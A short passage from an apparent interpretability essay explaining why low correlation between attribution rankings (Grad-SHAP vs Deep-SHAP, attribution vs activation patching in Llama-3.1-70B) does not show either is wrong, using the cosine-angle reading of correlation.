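Even if there were a single correct ranking, two good approximations of it could disagree substantially. Two rankings with a correlation of only 0.28 could both correlate with the correct one at up to 0.8. This follows from reading a correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 74 degrees, so a correct ranking halfway between the two would be 37 degrees from each, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because two methods can share the same error.

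Correlation is still useful for deciding whether one method can stand in for another. Neely and colleagues make this point about Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of Shapley values. The two methods' rankings had an average tau of only 0.28, and only 0.09 in the transformer. Neither method is necessarily wrong, but a researcher can't assume they are interchangeable.

The answer can depend on which part of the ranking a researcher needs. In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching could replace activation patching for finding the top attention heads, but not for ranking all of them. This is true whether or not activation patching is the right way to measure a head's importance.
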